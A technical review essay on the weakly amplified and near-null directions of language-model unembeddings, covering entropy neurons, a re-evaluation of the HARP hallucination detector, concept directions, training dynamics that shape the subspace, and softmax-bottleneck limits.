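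Tighidet and colleagues took the top-ranked token at each step. Llama-3-8B adds no biases after the division, so the scale route can't change its top token, and its changed answers must come from the direct route. The ablations are evidence that the neurons influence the choice of answer, but they don't show that information from the context lies in the null space. In Llama-3-8B, they don't isolate the scale route either.

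### Detecting false answers from the final state

HARP, the method of Hu and colleagues, uses the state's coordinates in the band, not just the length of its projection. It projects each token's final-layer state onto the 256 directions with the smallest singular values and feeds the result to a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The network gives each token a score between 0 and 1, and the answer's score is the highest of these. Hu and colleagues trained the network on ten sampled answers per question, labelling each true or false by comparing it with reference answers.

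On four question-answering datasets and two models, the reported AUROC ranged from 84.0 to 92.9%. Two of the datasets were also used to test the same number of features without the projection, and a projection onto randomly chosen singular directions. Those versions scored between 59.5 and 75.8%, while the bottom directions scored 84.0 to 89.4% on the same datasets. Taken at face value, this is evidence that the information is present in the band and harder to extract elsewhere.

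Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, reran HARP and found a problem with its test data. Hu and colleagues describe setting aside a quarter of the questions for testing, but their released code divides the *answers*. With ten answers per question and a quarter of them held out, the chance that a question appears on both sides is

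$$1-0.75^{10}-0.25^{10}\approx 94\% .$$

A detector can then do well by recognizing a question it has already seen and remembering how often the model got it wrong. Sharma and colleagues repeated the evaluation with both kinds of split and compared HARP with their own detector, which uses nine middle layers and no unembedding directions. All figures are AUROC percentages.

| Model and dataset | HARP as first reported | HARP rerun, split by answer | HARP rerun, split by question | Middle-layer detector, split by question |
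|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NQ-Open | 84.0 | 81.0 | 67.7 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 88.1 | 85.2 | 77.5 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 92.8 | 92.5 | 88.8 | 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TyDiQA | 88.4 | 91.8 | 79.9 | 87.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Open | 89.4 | 86.6 | 80.6 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 88.5 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 89.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 92.9 | 88.1 | 82.5 | 84.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TyDiQA | 86.6 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 82.5 |

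HARP's first reported scores are closer to those from the rerun by answer in all eight cases. On new questions, the scores fall by 4 to 13 points but stay well above chance.

These AUROC scores cover all answers, so they partly reflect how well a detector identifies questions the model tends to get wrong, which is an easier task. When Sharma and colleagues compared only true and false answers to the same question, HARP scored about 68% on TruthfulQA with both models. On TyDiQA, where a passage contains the answer, it scored 83% with the Qwen model and 76% with the Llama model.

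The middle-layer detector beat HARP in all eight settings, by 7 points on average, but it had the advantage of combining nine layers and used a different classifier. Single-layer tests in Qwen2.5-7B give a closer comparison. With 64 features from the final layer, chosen without reference to the unembedding, a linear classifier scored 83.3% on TyDiQA and 83.4% on TruthfulQA, against 79.9% and 77.5% for HARP's 256 directions. The test sets and training methods differ somewhat, so this comparison is still rough. On TruthfulQA, even the initial vectors of the answer's tokens, before any layer had processed them, gave 82.3%, so word choice apparently accounts for much of what makes a false answer detectable there.

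The advantage that Hu and colleagues found over random directions may therefore come partly from how they split the data. The band's content varies a lot between documents, so it could be good at identifying questions. Repeating their comparison on unseen questions would show how much of the advantage remains.

HARP reads the state after the final layer, so it can't show that any layer uses the information. Hu and colleagues did try one intervention at earlier layers, on a model that answered "Kaiyuan" when asked for the capital of the fictitious "Epsilon". When they removed between 8 and 64 of the bottom directions after layer 22 or 23, in most of its responses the model said it lacked the information. They tested only this question and didn't try removing other directions for comparison, so it's unclear whether the removal took away something specific to inventing answers or merely disturbed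 the model enough to make it cautious.

### Concept directions in the weak part of the spectrum

The swaps and detectors don't identify particular features in the band. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, looked for such features in 17 models. They took 27 contrasts, such as male and female, verb tenses, or English and French, and gave each model the paired words one at a time. For each contrast, they averaged the difference between the two words' final-layer states across all pairs to get a direction for the concept.

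They then measured where each direction lies relative to the unembedding's spectrum, using the eigenvectors of the unembedding's uncentred covariance. These are the singular directions of the raw matrix when every token is counted, and the variance along each one is proportional to its squared singular value. For each direction, they started from the strongest eigenvector and added weaker ones until together they accounted for half of the direction's squared length, then recorded the share of total variance covered. The average share was 93% for concept directions and 76% for random ones, so concept directions lean towards the weakly amplified end.

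This region, the last 7% of the variance, spans considerably more directions than the bottom 5%, which holds about 2% of the sum of squared singular values in Xu's ten models. The lean is extreme in several models, with a measure above 99% in Qwen3-8B and SmolLM2-1.7B, but absent in others. The two Llama 3.2 models scored about the same as random directions, and OLMoE scored lower than random directions, at 62% against 74%.

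Subtracting the two words' states cancels whatever they share, which could remove strongly amplified content and create the effect artificially. To check, Acharya and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features and linear classifier weights, neither of which involves subtraction. The effect persisted in the models where these methods worked.

These checks don't rule out a simpler explanation. Xu found that the states vary a great deal along weakly amplified directions, so any difference between two states should tend towards those directions, whether or not it represents a concept. Acharya and colleagues call the classifier test conservative because its penalty on large weights favours high-variance directions, but the directions along which the states vary include the weakly amplified ones. The checks should have used the difference between the states of unrelated words as a baseline.

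They did use such a baseline for the unembedding's own rows, and found the opposite. In four models, the differences between the rows of paired words leaned towards the strongly amplified directions, while differences between random pairs leaned slightly away. So the unembedding separates concepts such as "male" and "female" strongly, even though the model's final states for isolated words differ mostly along directions that it amplifies less.

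To test whether the location matters, Acharya and colleagues split each concept direction into its parts in the most and least amplified tenths of the spectrum. They added one part at a time to the states at four layers and measured how much the model's perplexity rose on ten encyclopedia passages. In Gemma-2-2B at one strength, the strongly amplified part raised perplexity by 4.8% and the weakly amplified part by 1.8%. In Llama-3.1-8B the increases were 383% and 223%. Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B showed no consistent difference or the reverse. Acharya and colleagues chose which strengths to report after seeing the results. The weakly amplified part would be expected to disrupt the model less, and perplexity doesn't measure whether the model used the added concept.

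They also tested how well a classifier could identify the part of speech of 6,585 English words from only the most amplified or the least amplified tenth of the directions in their states. In six of eight models it did better with the most amplified tenth, but by only 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In two Qwen2.5 models it did slightly better with the least amplified tenth. It scored between 51 and 64% with either tenth, against 78 to 86% with all directions. Both ends therefore carry grammatical information, in nearly equal amounts. The test did not include a random tenth of the directions, which would show whether either end holds more of this information than any other subspace of that size.

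## How the subspace arises in training

Entropy neurons and attention sinks both depend on an unembedding that maps some directions to nearly zero and on layers that write long vectors in those directions. Neither feature exists before training. Random matrix theory predicts that a matrix of GPT-2 Small's size, filled with independent random numbers, has all 768 singular values within about 12% of their typical size. The trained model's near-zero singular values must therefore have shrunk during training. Entropy neurons also form during pretraining, since Du and colleagues found largely the same ones in base and post-trained models.

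### The gradient along a null direction

Part of the explanation follows from the loss function. Take an RMSNorm model with final state $r$, divisor $s=\|r\|/\sqrt d$ and folded, centred unembedding $W$, so that the state contributes $\ell=Wr/s$ to the logits. If token $y$ comes next, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is $p-e_y$, where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for token $y$ and zeros elsewhere. Normalization fixes the length of its output, so its derivative removes the part of any change that points along $r$:

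$$\nabla_r\mathcal L=\frac1s\left(I-\frac{rr^\top}{\|r\|^2}\right)W^\top(p-e_y).$$

Now take a unit vector $n$ with $Wn=0$. The term $n^\top W^\top$ vanishes, and because $r^\top W^\top=s\,\ell^\top$, what remains is

$$n\cdot\nabla_r\mathcal L=-\frac{n\cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\,\bigl(\bar\ell-\ell_y\bigr),\qquad \bar\ell=\sum_t p_t\ell_t .$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the model's expected logit, the average of the logits weighted by its predicted probabilities. Gradient descent lengthens the existing null component when the expected logit exceeds the logit of the token that occurred, and shortens it when the expected logit is lower.

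In the worked example of the scale route, the state was $(2.4,\,1.8,\,4)$ and the unembedding ignored the third coordinate. The model gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.64, 0.35 and 0.01, so the expected logit was 2.16.

| Next token | Its logit | Expected logit minus its logit | Change in the third coordinate, per unit of step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | −0.24 | −0.04 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.36 | +0.06 |
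| C | −2.4 | 4.56 | +0.73 |

If the tokens occur as often as the model predicts, these changes average to zero. If A and B each occur half the time, the model is overconfident about A, so the average change is positive and the component grows, which flattens the prediction. The changes balance when the expected logit equals the observed token's logit on average, which is also the condition for the best softmax temperature. So null content responds only to the calibration of the next-token prediction.

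The push is proportional to the existing component, so a component of exactly zero gets no push, however overconfident the model is. Any nonzero component, positive or negative, grows under overconfidence, and the random initial weights provide components of both kinds.

The same formula applies to a last-layer neuron whose output weights lie in the null space. Where the model is overconfident, gradient descent raises the neuron's activation if it writes in the same direction as the existing content and lowers it if it writes in the opposite direction. This is consistent with neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small, which reduces the model's confidence. But the derivation gives only the sign of the gradient and does not show that this gradient produced the neuron. It leaves out weight decay and the rescaling of gradients by optimizers such as Adam. It is also incomplete for earlier layers, because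 later heads and neurons may read the direction and contribute their own gradients.

Along a weakly amplified direction $v_i$, the gradient has a second term,

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{s}\Bigl(\sum_t p_t a_{i,t}-a_{i,y}\Bigr),$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is the entry of $a_i$ for token $t$. This term does not depend on existing content. If the toy model's third column holds −0.3, 0.6 and −0.3, and the third coordinate starts at zero, a unit step lowers it by 0.08 when A comes next and raises it by 0.22 when B does. Content in such directions can therefore develop as an ordinary part of the prediction, with no need for a calibration error.

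### When the unembedding learns to read the content

Training changes the unembedding $W$ as well as the state. On a single training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ along the direction $n$ is $(u\cdot n)(p-e_y)$, where $u=r/s$ is the normalized state and $p-e_y$ is the prediction error. Once states have a component along $n$, $W$ therefore receives a gradient along $n$ too. The direction stays null only if this gradient averages to about zero over the training text for every token in the vocabulary.

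An informal experiment with a model the size of GPT-2 Small shows what happens when the products do not cancel. The model had 768 coordinates, 11 layers and no biases. The initial vector of "the" happened to have its most extreme value, −3.72, in coordinate 275. Since "the" makes up 3.4% of the text, the average input in that coordinate started at −0.22, one of the furthest from zero in the model.

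The layers' output weights started at zero, so the first training step could change only the unembedding. That step lowered the entries at coordinate 275 in the rows of about 9,000 tokens, mostly frequent ones that tend to follow "the", and raised them in the other rows. On the second step, the neurons began to push states towards the rows of likely next tokens, which made the coordinate more negative at 98% of positions. These more negative values then strengthened the same pattern in the unembedding.

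Coordinate 275 became an uncertainty direction within 600 steps, as the loss fell from 10.8 to 3.6. A state lying entirely along it produced roughly the word frequencies of the corpus, and neurons could add to it in ambiguous contexts or cancel it when they detected a specific fact. Coordinates 360 and 573 played the same role to a lesser degree. This evidence comes from one run, and a second run with a different starting value for "the" would directly test the proposed cause.

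The unembedding reads this direction strongly, and the direction lowers confidence directly, so it is the opposite of a null direction. The experiment is still relevant to null directions because it suggests that, in a model with no bias to store word frequencies, training can push the unembedding to read content that has the same sign almost everywhere. GPT-2 Small does have such a bias, in its final LayerNorm. Its average prediction errors can be close to zero without help from constant content, so the gradient that would make the unembedding read that content may be weak. A weak gradient would help keep a direction null, but something else must first shrink its singular value.

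### Dropout

Dropout sets randomly chosen coordinates to zero during training and scales up the others to compensate. Stolfo and colleagues proposed that dropout creates null directions by encouraging models to store information redundantly.

Suppose two coordinates both hold the value $x$, and the unembedding reads them with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. With a dropout rate of $q$, the logit has an average of $x(w_1+w_2)$ and a variance of

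$$x^2\,\frac{q}{1-q}\,(w_1^2+w_2^2).$$

If the sum of the weights is fixed, the variance is smallest when the weights are equal. The logits then depend on the two coordinates only through their sum, so the difference between the coordinates is a null direction.

To test the proposal, Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The unembedding's singular values were generally lower in the dropout version, and the gap was widest for roughly the ten smallest. This is the only controlled comparison here that bears on the last few singular values, and it supports dropout as one cause of their small size. But it used only one pair of small models, so it gives no estimate of how much two runs differ by chance.

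Stolfo and colleagues infer that entropy neurons are more common in models trained with dropout, but they compared only singular values. Dropout might also make null directions harder to use. If a neuron writes $(4,-4)$ into the two redundant coordinates, the unembedding maps the write to zero. If dropout removes the second coordinate, the remaining 4 passes through the unembedding and disturbs the logits. A null direction that lies along a single coordinate would avoid this problem. Counting entropy neurons in both Pythia models would show which effect is stronger.

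### Weight decay and tied embeddings

Weight decay multiplies a matrix by a number slightly below one at every step. This shrinks all singular values by the same factor, so weight decay alone cannot create a gap between them. A gap appears only if gradient updates counteract the decay in some directions but not others.

Weight decay can shrink a weight almost to zero if its gradient is exactly zero. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) examines this in OLMoE, an open model whose training schedule covered 5.13 trillion tokens. The input embeddings of tokens that never appeared in the text got no gradient, and 250 of 251 such vectors ended with lengths of about $3\times10^{-12}$. A direction of the unembedding would shrink this way only if no state ever had content along it. The bottom band fits this condition poorly, because its share of the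 states' content is far larger than its share of the directions.

Evidence on weight decay and the rest of the spectrum conflicts. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that stronger decay pushes weight matrices towards low rank, keeping a few large singular values and letting the rest become very small. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, found the reverse for the unembedding. They trained 108 models with 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and varied the settings systematically. Their measure was the effective rank,

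$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k q_k\log q_k\Bigr),\qquad q_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j},$$

which is highest when all singular values are equal. Lower weight decay reduced the effective rank substantially, and larger batches raised it.

This is good evidence against the simple idea that weight decay flattens the unembedding into fewer directions, but a small null space barely changes the effective rank. If 12 of 768 equal singular values fell to zero, the effective rank would fall by only 1.6%. The experiments therefore do not settle whether weight decay helps create near-zero directions.

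The spectrum depends on more than these settings. Late in training, the effective rank of Pythia-14M dropped sharply. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a matching model that differed in architecture only by running attention and the perceptron one after the other instead of in parallel, and its effective rank did not collapse.

Many models tie their embeddings, using one matrix both for the initial token vectors and as the unembedding. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings*, tying protects the unused tokens because the softmax gives every row of the output matrix a gradient at every step. Tying also means that, if the final normalization weights are equal, no token's initial vector has a component along an exactly null direction, so all content in that direction must come from position vectors or the layers.

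Tying the embedding and unembedding matrices probably does not determine whether a null space forms. GPT-2 and Gemma tie them and Phi-2 does not, yet entropy neurons act mainly through the scale route in GPT-2 Small and Phi-2, and much less so in Gemma. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence. None of the sources compares the smallest singular values of models that differ only in tying.

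### Normalization weights near zero

In the Qwen3 models, the near-zero directions come from final-normalization weights that are close to zero. The residual sinks that Qiu and colleagues found, coordinates that are large at almost every token, also have very small normalization weights.

The gradient along a null direction suggests how small normalization weights and large coordinate values could sustain each other. A small weight makes a coordinate nearly null, so the gradient on its value depends mainly on whether the other coordinates need rescaling. If the value then grows, the weight has to stay small to keep the coordinate from disturbing the output. The trained weights don't show whether the small weights or the large values came first. Saving the normalization weights and the coordinates' average size throughout training would show the order.

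Qiu and colleagues did test whether the large values serve to rescale the state. They started from a 2-billion-parameter model with gated attention and gave it other ways to rescale:

| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gated attention only | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| With a learned weight per coordinate before normalization | 640 | 1.954 |
| With a learned gate after normalization | 430 | 1.951 |

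The weights before normalization can amplify a moderate coordinate just before the division, so the residual stream no longer needs to contain an extreme one. The gate rescales the normalized state directly. Both changes shrank the largest activations by more than three quarters and slightly lowered the loss. This is fairly strong evidence that large activations exist because they rescale the other coordinates. It is weaker evidence about the final null space, because the changes affected normalization throughout the network and the table does not list the last layer separately.

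### Plausible tokens and small singular values

None of these causes explains why the bottom band separates the leading candidates so well. One theory starts from the fact that only a few tokens ever follow a given context. After "She is excellent at her role as a", the training text may contain "doctor" or "lawyer" but never "run". To match the data exactly, the model must give "run" a probability of zero, and a softmax can do that only if the gap between the logit for "run" and the logits for the other two grows without limit. The gap between "doctor" and "lawyer" should settle at the log of their frequency ratio.

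*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyzes gradient descent when the context vectors are fixed and only the unembedding learns. It proves that one part of the matrix converges to finite values that reproduce the odds among possible tokens, while a perpendicular part keeps growing and separates possible tokens from impossible ones. The proof assumes that the context vectors allow the model to fit all the training frequencies.

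If two plausible tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30%, their logits differ by 0.85. Keeping the total probability of 50,000 implausible tokens near 1% requires their logits to be about 15 below those of the plausible tokens. If the large gaps lie along some singular directions and the small ones along others, the directions with small gaps should have smaller singular values.

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to context vectors that also change in training. The paper replaced the network with vectors that can take any value, and analysed the limit where the penalty on large weights goes to zero. In that limit, the logits are the sum of a finite part that encodes the next-token frequencies and a growing low-rank part that depends only on which tokens can follow each context. A four-layer transformer trained on simplified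 children's stories behaved much as predicted. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) adds that linguistic concepts emerge as principal components of the table of which words can follow which contexts.

The analysis assumes conditions far from those of a large language model. It needs at least as many coordinates as tokens. The four-layer test had 128 coordinates for 104 tokens, whereas Pythia-1B has 2,048 coordinates for 50,304. The analysis also assumes that training continues until the loss reaches its minimum on the training text. Separately, the finite and growing parts are perpendicular as matrices, but this does not guarantee that they occupy different singular directions of the unembedding.

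Xu proposed the link to the unembedding's spectrum and found support for half of it. In all ten models, movement between the two leading candidates made up a larger share of the prediction change in the bottom band than in the top band, relative to random changes. The theory also implies that the top band should mainly separate plausible tokens from implausible ones, but Qwen3-8B was the only model where movement between the leading pair and the rest made up a larger share in the top band. Xu therefore says the subspace may arise this way in training, and suggests tracking the directions during training and comparing different training objectives.

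Even if the theory is correct, it can explain weakly amplified directions but not exactly null ones. It gives the directions a function in the prediction, and a model that stored the odds of plausible tokens along an exactly null direction could not express those odds.

### Errors on the way back through the unembedding

The unembedding also filters the training signal. The logit gradient has one entry per token, and multiplying it by $W^\top$ reduces it to the state's much smaller number of dimensions. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) found that in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, 95 to 99% of the gradient's norm falls in the part that $W^\top$ sends to zero. This part is perpendicular to the surviving part, so their squared lengths add, and the surviving part is still about 14 to 31% as long as the full gradient. This agrees with the cosine similarities of 0.1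 to 0.3 that the paper reports between the surviving part and the full gradient.

The part of the logit gradient that disappears in backpropagation lies in a different null space from the one discussed so far. This space consists of the logit patterns that no state can produce, and its dimension is the vocabulary size minus the number of coordinates in the state. It would exist even if all singular values of the unembedding were equal. Each near-zero direction of the state adds only one dimension to the tens of thousands already lost.

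What matters here is that the forward and backward passes use the same singular values. If a unit step along $v_i$ moves the logits by $\sigma_i$, the logit error along $a_i$ returns to the state with the same factor $\sigma_i$. For an exactly null direction the returned error is zero, and only the calibration term is left. It is tempting to conclude that weakly amplified directions also learn slowly, but the size of the error along $a_i$ matters too. If the next token is drawn from the model's own prediction, the average squared error signal along $v_i$ is proportional to

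$$\sigma_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(a_i),$$

which is twice the Fisher term of a unit step. Xu measured the Fisher term of random directions inside the bottom band, and in every model it was larger on average than that of random directions in the whole space. At the end of training, then, the band receives a stronger direct error signal per direction than the average, because the model's uncertainty is concentrated on tokens that differ there.

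Godey and Artzi argue that the compression slows training. They trained models with the same six-layer, 4,096-coordinate network on 11 billion tokens, giving each an unembedding of a different rank. The validation loss improved with every doubling of the rank from 32 to 4,096, and the full-rank model reached the final loss of the rank-32 model after 700 million tokens. The smallest reduction they tested removes half of the directions, whereas GPT-2 Small gives up 12 of 768, so their results may not mean that keeping such a small null space is wasteful.

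A low-rank unembedding also limits the predictions that a model can make. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) separates this from the backward effect by reducing only the rank of the gradient sent to the state, leaving the logits and the unembedding's own update intact. In a model with 96 coordinates, halving the gradient's rank raised the validation loss by 0.06, while halving the unembedding's rank raised it by 0.18. The part of the gradient that never reaches the state still trains the unembedding, and removing it from that update in a smaller model raised the loss by 0.63. Both models are tiny, with five runs per condition in the first test and three in the second. The results suggest that most of the harm from a low-rank unembedding comes from the forward pass, where missing directions restrict the logits.

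## What the subspace costs under the softmax bottleneck

A direction in the unembedding's null space cannot help a model distinguish tokens. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, gives typical sizes of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens for the vocabulary and 768 to 8,192 coordinates for the state. The logits can therefore vary along far fewer independent directions than there are tokens, and each null direction removes one of them.

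### The rank of the logits

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) proved in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that this shortage of dimensions limits the rank of a model's logits. In a table of the logits with a row for every possible context and a column for every token, each row is the product of one hidden state and the same unembedding matrix. Every row is therefore a weighted sum of the same $d$ vectors over the vocabulary, so the table's rank (the largest number of linearly independent rows) is at most $d$, however many contexts and tokens there are. A bias added after the unembedding raises this limit by one.

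The true language has such a table too, with the log of each token's true probability as its entries. Call it $A$. The softmax ignores a constant added to a whole row, so a model predicts perfectly if its logits equal $A$ up to one constant per row, and these constants change the rank by at most one. It follows that if

$$d<\mathrm{rank}(A)-1 ,$$

the model gets the distribution wrong in at least one context, no matter how powerful the network that computes the states is. This limit is the softmax bottleneck. The theorem concerns exact matches and does not say how large the errors are.

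A model with a one-dimensional hidden state $h$ and three tokens illustrates the softmax bottleneck. If the tokens' unembedding rows are 1, 0 and −1, their logits are $h$, 0 and $-h$. At $h=1$, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. For any $h$, the square of the middle token's probability equals the product of the other two, so the model cannot produce a distribution such as 10%, 80% and 10%.

Nobody can measure the rank of $A$ directly, and Yang and colleagues gave only plausibility arguments that it is high. The word "north", for instance, often precedes "korea" in international news but rarely does in a textbook on American domestic history. They argued that a few hundred patterns are unlikely to cover all such dependencies.

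Their remedy, the mixture of softmaxes, computes several states for each context, applies the same unembedding and softmax to each, and averages the resulting probabilities. The log of this average is not linear in the states, so the rank limit no longer applies. Averaging the states before the softmax would not remove the limit, because the average is still a single state with $d$ coordinates. On the Penn Treebank, a small news corpus, the mixture lowered the perplexity of a recurrent language model from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters.

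*MultiHashFormer* (2026) restates the theorem for current language models. But the rank may not explain why mixtures help. In an extensive empirical study, *On the SoftMax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models* found no strong link between the rank of the log-probabilities and performance.

### Tokens that can never rank first

In the one-coordinate model, the middle token can never be the single most probable token. The first token is most probable when $h$ is positive, the third is most probable when $h$ is negative, and all three tie at 33% when $h=0$. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proves the general version. If a token's row lies strictly inside the convex hull of the unembedding rows, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, then in every context at least one token on the hull has a higher probability, ignoring biases.

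A mixture of softmaxes does not remove this limit. Under a mixture, the probability of a token with row $w$ has the form

$$\sum_k c_k\,e^{h_k\cdot w},\qquad c_k>0 ,$$

which is a convex function of $w$, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the hull. In the one-coordinate model, averaging the predictions for $h=2$ and $h=-2$ gives 44%, 12% and 44%. A single softmax could not produce these two peaks, but the middle token is still not the favourite.

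Demeter and colleagues looked for interior words in small recurrent models, some with an ordinary softmax and some with a mixture of softmaxes. An exact test was too slow, so they used an approximate one. They then found the highest probability each flagged word reached anywhere in the training text and averaged the 500 largest of these values.

| Coordinates | Words flagged, softmax | Average peak probability | Words flagged, mixture | Average peak probability |
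|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6,155 | 0.004% | 4,631 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 5,205 | 0.018% | 4,371 | 8.6% |
| 200 | 2,064 | 0.113% | 2,009 | 40.0% |

The counts are unreliable because Demeter and colleagues set the test's threshold so that it flagged at least 1,000 words in each model. The flagged words' average peak probability of 40% also looks too high for truly interior words. A word that always ranks below another can never exceed 50%, so an average this close to that limit suggests that many of the flagged words could rank first.

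Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, replaced the approximate test with an exact one. Token $t$ can rank first if some state $x$ satisfies

$$(w_i-w_t)\cdot x+(b_i-b_t)<0\quad\text{for every other token } i ,$$

where $b$ holds the biases. A linear programme, a standard optimization method for such inequalities, either finds a suitable $x$ or proves that there is none. A faster search settled most tokens first.

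In the seven language models checked, including GPT-2 and BERT, every token could rank first. Among 143 translation models, 13 had tokens that could not, and all 13 came from one family with 512 coordinates and a softmax bias. Most of these unreachable tokens were single characters or garbled fragments, and only two were recognizable word stems. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the same check found no unreachable tokens in two more language models.

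High dimension explains why the problem faded. For 10,000 random rows, Grivas and colleagues expect no unreachable tokens beyond about 30 coordinates, because nearly every row is then a corner of the convex hull. GPT-2 Small keeps about 756 well-amplified directions, so its null space should have little effect here. The check accepts any state whose coordinates lie between −100 and 100, whereas the final normalization allows only states of one length. This gap makes no difference in models without biases, where the ranking depends only on the state's direction.

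### Predictions with several peaks

Even if every token can rank first, many orderings of the tokens are impossible. With four tokens and two coordinates, Grivas and colleagues count only 12 possible orderings out of 24. Chang and McCallum (2022) showed in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* that this limit can affect common words.

Their example is a jester who must bow to "the woman or the king" first, where the next word should be "woman" or "king". In many models the rows of related words form a parallelogram, so that $w_{\text{king}}+w_{\text{woman}}=w_{\text{queen}}+w_{\text{man}}$. Taking the dot product with any state $h$ gives

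$$h\cdot w_{\text{king}}+h\cdot w_{\text{woman}}=h\cdot w_{\text{queen}}+h\cdot w_{\text{man}} .$$

If the logits of "king" and "woman" are both 4, those of "queen" and "man" average 4, so at least one of them is 4 or more. "King" and "woman" therefore can't be the two most likely tokens by a clear margin. This holds for any number of coordinates, as long as the rows for "king" and "woman" have the same sum as the rows for "queen" and "man".

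Real parallelograms are only approximate, so the correct ranking is possible in principle, but the lead of the two right words is limited by how far the four words deviate from an exact parallelogram. To test whether this limit matters in practice, Chang and McCallum fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, with its word vectors fixed, on sentences that end in one of two words from such a foursome. A mixture of three softmaxes lowered validation perplexity from 2.30 to 1.75 for words at opposite corners, such as "king" and "woman", but only from 2.11 to 1.87 for words at neighbouring corners, such as "king" and "queen".

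The gain on ordinary web text was much smaller. Three softmaxes lowered GPT-2 Small's perplexity from 18.72 to 18.63. Chang and McCallum's design reached 18.29, but it also reads states from earlier layers and positions. A single softmax with that extra input reached 18.50, so about half of their design's gain comes from the extra input rather than from modelling several peaks.

The deviation from an exact parallelogram matters for the effective null space because only that deviation lets a model separate the two pairs. Xu found that weakly amplified directions help separate the leading candidates, so zeroing out those directions could make some of these ties harder to break.

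### What one null direction buys

GPT-2 Small is subject to these limits and still has 12 near-zero directions out of 768. Stolfo and colleagues found this striking, since it looks as if the model "deliberately limits its representational power". Counting degrees of freedom (the quantities a model can vary independently) shows that the first of these directions may not reduce that power at all.

Take an RMSNorm model and ignore the biases. Normalization fixes the length of the state, so only $d-1$ of its $d$ coordinates can vary independently. As *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes it, normalization puts the states on the surface of a sphere, and the unembedding stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipsoid. Let $u$ be the normalized state before the learned weights $\gamma$, and let $y_i=\sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot u)$ be the position of the logits along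 $a_i$. Since $\|u\|^2=d$, the logits satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Bigl(\frac{y_i}{\sigma_i}\Bigr)^2=d .$$

If $\sigma_d=0$, the logits have no component along $a_d$, and the other components satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d-1}\Bigl(\frac{y_i}{\sigma_i}\Bigr)^2=d-(v_d\cdot u)^2\le d .$$

The model can vary how much length it puts along $v_d$, so the logits can now lie anywhere inside the ellipsoid as well as on its surface.

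| Exactly null directions | Possible logits | Degrees of freedom | Rank of the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | surface of an ellipsoid in $d$ dimensions | $d-1$ | $d$ |
| 1 | solid ellipsoid in $d-1$ dimensions | $d-1$ | $d-1$ |
| $k$ | solid ellipsoid in $d-k$ dimensions | $d-k$ | $d-k$ |

The first null direction therefore removes one pattern of logit differences but lets the model adjust the common scale of all the others, so there is no net loss in degrees of freedom. Each additional null direction removes a degree of freedom without adding another, because the scale depends only on the total length of the component in the null space. LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes one more dimension in every row of the table.

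The effective null space of GPT-2 Small takes up 12 directions, or 1.6% of the total. Losing one of them doesn't reduce the degrees of freedom, but losing the other 11 reduces them by about 1.4%. This count doesn't explain why those 11 are in the null space, though dropout might.

The scale does not restore the lost rank. Changing the scale in one context multiplies that context's row of the logit table by a positive number, which leaves the table's rank unchanged. A model with 12 exactly null directions is still limited to $d-12$ linearly independent patterns of logits, plus one for the biases.

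A variation on the earlier worked example shows why it is useful to have a null coordinate for scaling the logits. The normalized state was $(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$, the rows were A $=(5,0,0)$, B $=(0,5,0)$ and C $=(-5,0,0)$, and the third coordinate was null. Suppose a fourth token D has the row $(0,0,5)$, so the third coordinate is no longer null. To shrink the logits of A and B to 0.6 times their size, the model has to put 0.8 or −0.8 into that coordinate. With 0.8, D becomes the most likely token at 76%, while −0.8 reduces D to 0.1% and gives the intended less confident prediction, with A at 64% and B at 35%.

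So a readable direction can also store length, as long as it lowers only the logits of tokens that are implausible in that context. This weakens the case that a model needs a null direction. But real unembeddings have far more tokens than dimensions, and each readable direction affects many tokens, so a large write along one will usually change the logits of some plausible tokens.

The ellipsoid also shows the difference between near-zero and weakly amplified directions. If the smallest singular value is close to zero, the ellipsoid is almost flat, so a model can reach almost any point within its outline while staying on the surface. In Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B, the ellipsoid is only moderately shorter along the axes of the bottom band, so these models keep the full rank but can't freely adjust the logit scale through the band.

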